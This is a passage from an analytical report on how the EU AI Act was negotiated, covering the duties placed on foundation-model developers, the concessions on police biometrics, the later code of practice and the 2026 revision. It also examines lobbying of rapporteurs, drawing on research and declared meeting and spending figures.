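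Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, and compared with the three governments' paper, it had. The duties are in the law, companies can be fined for breaking them, and codes only help companies comply. But the Parliament lost a good deal of Article 28b. Most developers no longer had to reduce the risks of their models, correct biased data or run a quality management system. Kutterer describes the result as mixing the Parliament's substance with the Council's structure and elements from the EU's laws on online platforms. The tiers also addressed the complaint that Article 28b had treated start-ups the same way as Google.

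### Did the Parliament give up its biometrics ban in return?

The Parliament did much worse on policing. It had wanted to ban real-time biometric identification in public spaces altogether. The final Act lets police use it to search for victims of certain crimes, prevent terrorist attacks and find people suspected of listed serious offences. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not police or border guards. One explanation is that the Parliament conceded on policing to save the rules for foundation models.

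There is some support for this. In November, Tudorache told IAPP that foundation models, police use and governance were "interlinked" and that negotiators had to solve them in parallel. The order of events in December also fits. According to *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023), the Parliament's negotiators came under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position on policing once they had agreed on models.

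But the governments were already pressing for most of what they won on policing before the dispute over models broke out. In its October note, weeks before the three governments' paper, the presidency proposed exceptions for abducted, trafficked or sexually exploited victims, for terrorist threats and for suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, with a judge's approval. It also suggested limiting the emotion recognition ban to work and education. The December deal broadly followed these proposals.

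The trades that the sources document were within the part of the Act on rights and policing. In its note of 24 November, the presidency tied a light version of the Parliament's fundamental rights assessment to the bans and the police exceptions. It also offered more Commission oversight in exchange for letting police deploy unassessed systems in urgent cases. Benifei described a similar trade on 6 December, saying that the Parliament had to balance concessions on exceptions with independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". No source shows a direct trade of concessions on biometrics for concessions on foundation models, though a tacit one is possible because both were part of a single package.

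### The votes of 2024

The argument over models continued after the deal. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) reports that approval remained uncertain until national ambassadors backed the text on 2 February 2024. IMCO and LIBE approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Baccini, 2024). The full Parliament followed on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Compared with the June 2023 vote, abstentions had fallen by almost half, while votes against had risen from 28 to 46.

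### The code of practice

The deal left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission's new AI Office. The Parliament had no vote on the code. According to Fortune, under the first two drafts providers were to treat large-scale discrimination and threats to democracy as systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved these to a list of risks that providers could choose to consider.

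Benifei and other former negotiators protested in a letter to the Commission on 25 March. The signatories included Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Spanish presidency, so the complaint came from outside the Parliament too. They wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the deal. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports them, because it names fundamental rights and society as a whole. But it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. Kutterer had asked in January 2024 whether this would exclude familiar problems, such as bias, that smaller models also have. The negotiators had left the definition ambiguous, which gave the drafters of the code room to make the assessments voluntary.

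Benifei, who chaired the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, told Fortune that American pressure might have played a part, but he was hopeful after meeting the AI Office's experts. In July 2025 he accepted the final code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). Benifei, as co-chair of the Parliament's working group on implementing the Act, made the statement with Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew. Tudorache left the Parliament in 2024 and did not sign the March letter.

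### The revision of 2026

McNamara then became a rapporteur for the Act's first revision, alongside Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP. The Commission had proposed the revision in November 2025, mainly to simplify the law and postpone some of the high-risk rules due to apply from 2 August 2026. The negotiators were under pressure to reach a deal before that date, because otherwise the original rules would take effect.

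A trilogue on 28 April 2026 failed. A Council of the European Union note written two days later attributes this mainly to a dispute over AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The Parliament wanted to move some or all of these products out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and almost every government objected. The note is hardly neutral, since the presidency calls its own counter-offer "very generous" in it. The two sides were closer on a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They had a preliminary text for the ban before the next trilogue. They reached a deal on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it in June.

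None of the five points still open at the end of April concerned the duties that Benifei and Tudorache had negotiated for model developers. The closest was about who should supervise an AI system, such as a chatbot, when one company makes both the system and the model it is based on. The negotiators had to divide this work between the AI Office and national authorities.

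## Why do lobbyists seek out rapporteurs, and what does the record show?

Lobbyists seek out rapporteurs because meeting a rapporteur can influence more of a law than meeting almost any other MEP. The rapporteur writes the first draft of the Parliament's position and later leads its side in trilogue. Rapporteurs usually have only a few assistants and need to find out quickly what a clause would cost and whether engineers could comply with it, which the companies concerned often know.

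Marshall's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Organised Interest Representation and the European Parliament* (2012), treats lobbying as a supply of information. Lobbyists offer credible but selective facts, which MEPs use to judge what a policy would do. Lobbyists have a reason to be accurate, because an MEP they mislead may not meet them again, but that risk doesn't give them a reason to share every relevant fact.

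Lobbyists mostly approach MEPs who already agree with them, but rapporteurs are an exception. Over a third of the amendments that survive the committee stage come from the rapporteur's draft report, so an organisation has strong reason to lobby even a rapporteur who dislikes its views. Rapporteurs also have a reason to hear opponents, because their reports need a majority. Once the draft is out, lobbyists return to their allies. Of the 77 who answered Marshall's question about this stage, 47 said they never asked an opponent to table an amendment. Marshall's thesis also found that the open amendment stage affects the final report at least as much as the rapporteur's draft does. A company that disliked Benifei and Tudorache's draft in 2022 therefore still had good reason to approach other MEPs.

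### Assistants and committee officials

Some of the lobbying goes through staff. An assistant who spoke to Schyns said that successful lobbyists find it "more productive to meet with the assistant", because assistants and political advisers do the drafting. The assistant added that a company like Microsoft has an office a hundred metres from the Parliament and builds these relationships long before a particular law reaches Parliament.

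Marshall studied a less visible route, through the committee secretariats, whose officials help with reports and must stay neutral. Suppose a software company tells a rapporteur that a testing rule is unworkable, and the rapporteur asks the committee official whether that is true. The official worked on consumer credit until last year, so she asks the Commission and a trade association to which the company belongs. The association repeats the company's argument, and the official passes it on to the rapporteur as independent advice.

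To find out whether this happens, Marshall interviewed 94 lobbyists, 39 secretariat officials and 34 MEPs or assistants between 2007 and 2010, and added the results of a 2007 questionnaire. Among MEPs, 72 per cent named the secretariat as a main source for checking what lobbyists told them, a higher share than for any other source. The officials in turn relied mostly on the Commission (80 per cent) and on other lobbyists (just under half). Of the 85 lobbyists who could judge, 66 had also taken to the secretariat more than half of the concerns they raised with rapporteurs. Twelve of the 39 officials said they had written at least one entire draft report for a rapporteur.

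The lobbyists and MEPs interviewed worked with three committees, including IMCO. An IMCO official complained in 2009 that hardly anyone on the staff remembered the background to a law, because the Parliament had begun moving officials on after three years at most. But the interviews took place more than a decade before the AI Act. They show how information reaches rapporteurs but not whether it changed a text, a question Marshall left to later research.

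### Business groups and rapporteurs

*Shop till you drop?* (Pakull, Marshall and Bernhagen, 2020) tested whether business groups and other groups approach different MEPs. In 2015 the researchers invited 2,038 associations active in Brussels to take a survey, and 734 did. Each reported, on a five-step scale from never to at least weekly, how often in the past year it had sought access to rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, to ordinary MEPs and to other EU bodies. The researchers then compared business groups with other groups of similar budget, age and technical output.

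Business groups had 48 per cent higher odds than non-business groups of lobbying rapporteurs and shadows more frequently, but 31 per cent lower odds of lobbying ordinary MEPs more frequently. If half of the non-business groups contacted rapporteurs at least once a month, the model would predict that about 60 per cent of comparable business groups did. For ordinary MEPs, the same starting point would give about 41 per cent. Pakull and colleagues suggest that rapporteurs need the technical information that businesses have, while other groups have already spent much of their effort on the Commission's consultations. Ordinary MEPs are easier to see and want to know what voters think.

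The survey left out individual firms, so it does not cover Google or Microsoft lobbying in their own names. It has an advantage over the AI Act figures because the researchers asked lobbyists directly instead of relying on what MEPs chose to declare.

### The meetings on AI

Most of the figures for the AI Act come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. It used Parltrack's collection of the meetings that MEPs had published on the Parliament's website. Schyns found that by mid-January 2023, MEPs had declared 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of the meetings and civil society groups for 13 per cent.

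Google had the most meetings, with 28. The European consumer organisation BEUC followed with 18, Microsoft with 14, Siemens with 12, European Digital Rights with 11 and Meta with 10. AlgorithmWatch, another campaign group, was also in the top ten. Civil society representatives told Schyns that they found the Parliament more receptive than the Council. EPP and Renew members held 61 per cent of the meetings with industry but only 23 per cent of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left held 13 per cent of the industry meetings and nearly half of the civil society ones.

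Corporate Europe Observatory later counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs declared in 2023 up to 12 October. Two-thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten was with civil society. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings. OpenAI, a newcomer among the leading lobbyists, had seven. MEPs held 225 of the meetings before the plenary vote in June, including 67 in March, when the rapporteurs presented their proposal on general-purpose AI. The American Chamber had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

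Little is publicly known about what the lobbyists said in these meetings, because freedom of information requests do not cover MEPs as they do the Commission. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens described some of her meetings to the Observatory. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her that it was doing all it could on safety and asked for "flexibility". Microsoft's ethics staff argued for voluntary commitments.

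The companies' papers for other institutions are more detailed. Google wanted the duties to fall on companies that adapt a general-purpose model, and Microsoft told the Czech presidency in 2022 that the Act needed no section on general-purpose systems. After the June vote, both asked governments to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the format that trilogue negotiators use, with its own wording in the fourth column. On the other side, more than a hundred civil society organisations signed a statement against letting companies decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

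### What Benifei and Tudorache declared

It is unclear how many of these meetings Benifei and Tudorache held. The Observatory broke its totals down by lobbyist and political group, and no separate count of the two men's declared meetings from 2021 to 2024 was available. *The Elephant in the Room* (Teixeira, Hinds and Pearson, 2022), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, ranked the 15 MEPs who had published the most meetings between July 2019 and June 2022. Neither rapporteur was among them, so neither can have published more than the 271 meetings of the MEP in fifteenth place. But rapporteurs only had to publish their meetings by the time of the votes on their file, and the committees did not vote on the AI Act until May 2023, so the ranking may leave out some meetings the two had already held.

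The data on Benifei since 2024 are better. *Brando BENIFEI* (2026), an online profile based on the Parliament's records, lists 199 meetings with 162 organisations between September 2024 and May 2026, which ranks him 84th among 718 MEPs. Many of the meetings were about trade with the United States. On AI and digital policy, he met the Future of Life Institute at least three times, as well as OpenAI, Meta, Huawei, Samsung and the European Trade Union Confederation. He was no longer the Act's rapporteur by then, although he was a shadow rapporteur for its 2026 revision. The list is therefore weak evidence of whom he met during the original talks.

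Benifei (2025) says that during those talks he listened to people whom welfare algorithms had wrongly flagged as fraudsters, workers shut out by automated hiring, and associations worried about surveillance. He chose these examples himself, but consumer and digital rights groups were among the Parliament's most frequent visitors on AI.

Some contacts would not appear in a list of meetings. In April 2022 Benifei and Voss took part in a Google-sponsored Politico conference, according to Schyns. At the event, a Google vice-president argued that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

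### How reliable are the counts?

EUmatrix's *MEP Stakeholder Outreach Index* consistently ranks rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs among the MEPs with the most contacts. When the Parliament was drafting its position on the AI Act, they would have ranked high even if lobbyists had treated all MEPs alike, because only committee chairs, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and only the meetings connected with that role.

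Many MEPs who had to publish their meetings did not. The two shadow rapporteurs of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, reported no meetings on the Act even after Schyns contacted them, and other MEPs declared theirs only when she asked. Teixeira and colleagues found that the Greens and Renew were the only groups in which more than half of the members published at least one meeting in the year to June 2022. EPP members published far fewer meetings than members of some smaller groups, so the EPP's recorded share of the industry meetings on AI is probably too low.

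The Observatory also defined a meeting on AI broadly. The count to January 2023 included meetings since 2019 that mentioned AI in any form, or the special committee on AI that Tudorache chaired, and some of them had nothing to do with the Act. Only 52 of the 277 meetings declared for 2023 took place after the June vote, but rapporteurs and shadows may not yet have declared meetings held during the trilogues, since the next votes were months away. Lobbyists had also turned to the Commission, where meetings on AI peaked in June and July.

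The entries contain little detail. One in Transparency International EU's *SME Europe meetings* (2025) records that Voss, as shadow rapporteur, met the small-business organisation SME Europe on 7 September 2022 and lists the subject as "AI Act". It does not show what SME Europe asked for or whether Voss agreed. Lobbyists prefer MEPs who share their views, so frequent meetings may result from agreement rather than cause it.

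### Did lobbying remove the high-risk label?

The Observatory argues that the technology companies' efforts "appear to have been successful". It points out that in the months after the March peak, the Parliament moved away from high-risk requirements for all general-purpose AI and adopted the lighter duties of Article 28b. The companies had asked for something similar and had much better access than their critics. Microsoft later welcomed the Parliament's "more targeted approach".

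But the Parliament had never agreed to put the label on all general-purpose AI. The Greens and the Left had asked for that, but even with the Social Democrats they needed some votes from Renew, the EPP or the ECR for a majority, and all three had favoured narrower rules since before ChatGPT. The rapporteurs' own, more limited entry for text generators also had the drafting problem Voss had pointed out. The lack of votes and the drafting problem can explain the entry's removal even if the March meetings had no effect.

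Lobbying could still have worked earlier, by shaping what the centre-right wanted. Google was publicly making its case weeks before the June 2022 deadline for amendments, and Renew's amendment was similar to Google's position. However, Svenja Hahn and her colleagues justified the amendment by citing a proposal in the Council, where companies had also been lobbying. The sources do not show where the idea began. Article 28b is also hard to call a victory for the companies, since Google and Microsoft spent the following months trying to remove parts of it.

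The Observatory publishes its data and explains how it sorted them, so others can check its counts. Its conclusions go further than its counts support. On the eve of the final vote in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner groups said that corporate influence had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted from the rules". That is an exaggeration, because the final Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models.

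Google and Meta did not respond when Schyns asked for comment, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" the request. Microsoft had told the Czech presidency that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose. Allied for Startups, a lobby group that Google, Microsoft and Meta help to fund, said that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the rules would affect many European start-ups too. But the European Digital SME Alliance, which also represents small firms, advised its members against signing an industry letter on the subject because exempting the large developers would leave small companies with the work of complying.

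### Disclosure and spending since the Act

The Parliament tightened its rules after Qatargate, the bribery scandal that broke in December 2022. All MEPs and their assistants must now publish their meetings with lobbyists. They may still meet organisations that are not in the Transparency Register, which senior Commission officials may not, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?*

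*MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025), written for the same organisation, reports that MEPs published over 30,000 meetings in the first year after the 2024 election, more than four times the number in a similar period of the previous term. Porche attributes most of the rise to the new rules, which suggests that the old data missed a great many meetings. However, 88 MEPs had not declared any. MEPs have to publish only scheduled meetings, and they most often described the subject as "exchange of views". The penalties include simple reprimands, which Porche considers too weak.

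Disclosure also does not settle who should become a rapporteur. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the EPP who used to run Meta's lobbying in Brussels, is a rapporteur on a 2025 proposal to simplify the EU's data rules. In February 2026 seven watchdog groups complained that Salla should have declared a possible conflict of interest, which would have led to a committee vote. In *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026), Salla said that she had followed the rules, sold her Meta shares in 2023 and had no remaining ties to the company.

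The digital industry's declared budgets for lobbying the EU rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The figures come from the Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, and are based on organisations' own entries in the Transparency Register. The two groups estimated that 890 people lobbied full-time on technology in 2025, up from 699 two years earlier, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Of these, 437 had badges for the Parliament.

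The large technology companies in a 2026 ranking of 173 companies and trade associations from all sectors spent €73 million on lobbying, nearly 60 per cent more than in 2020. Meta spent €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*. The €73 million total is lower than the €151 million for 2025 because it leaves out the rest of the digital industry.

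A *Financial Times* analysis from October 2026 counted companies' meetings with the Parliament and the Commission since the 2024 election. Google and its subsidiaries had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, according to *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). No European company had as many. These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, from app stores to data protection, and do not separate rapporteurs from other MEPs.
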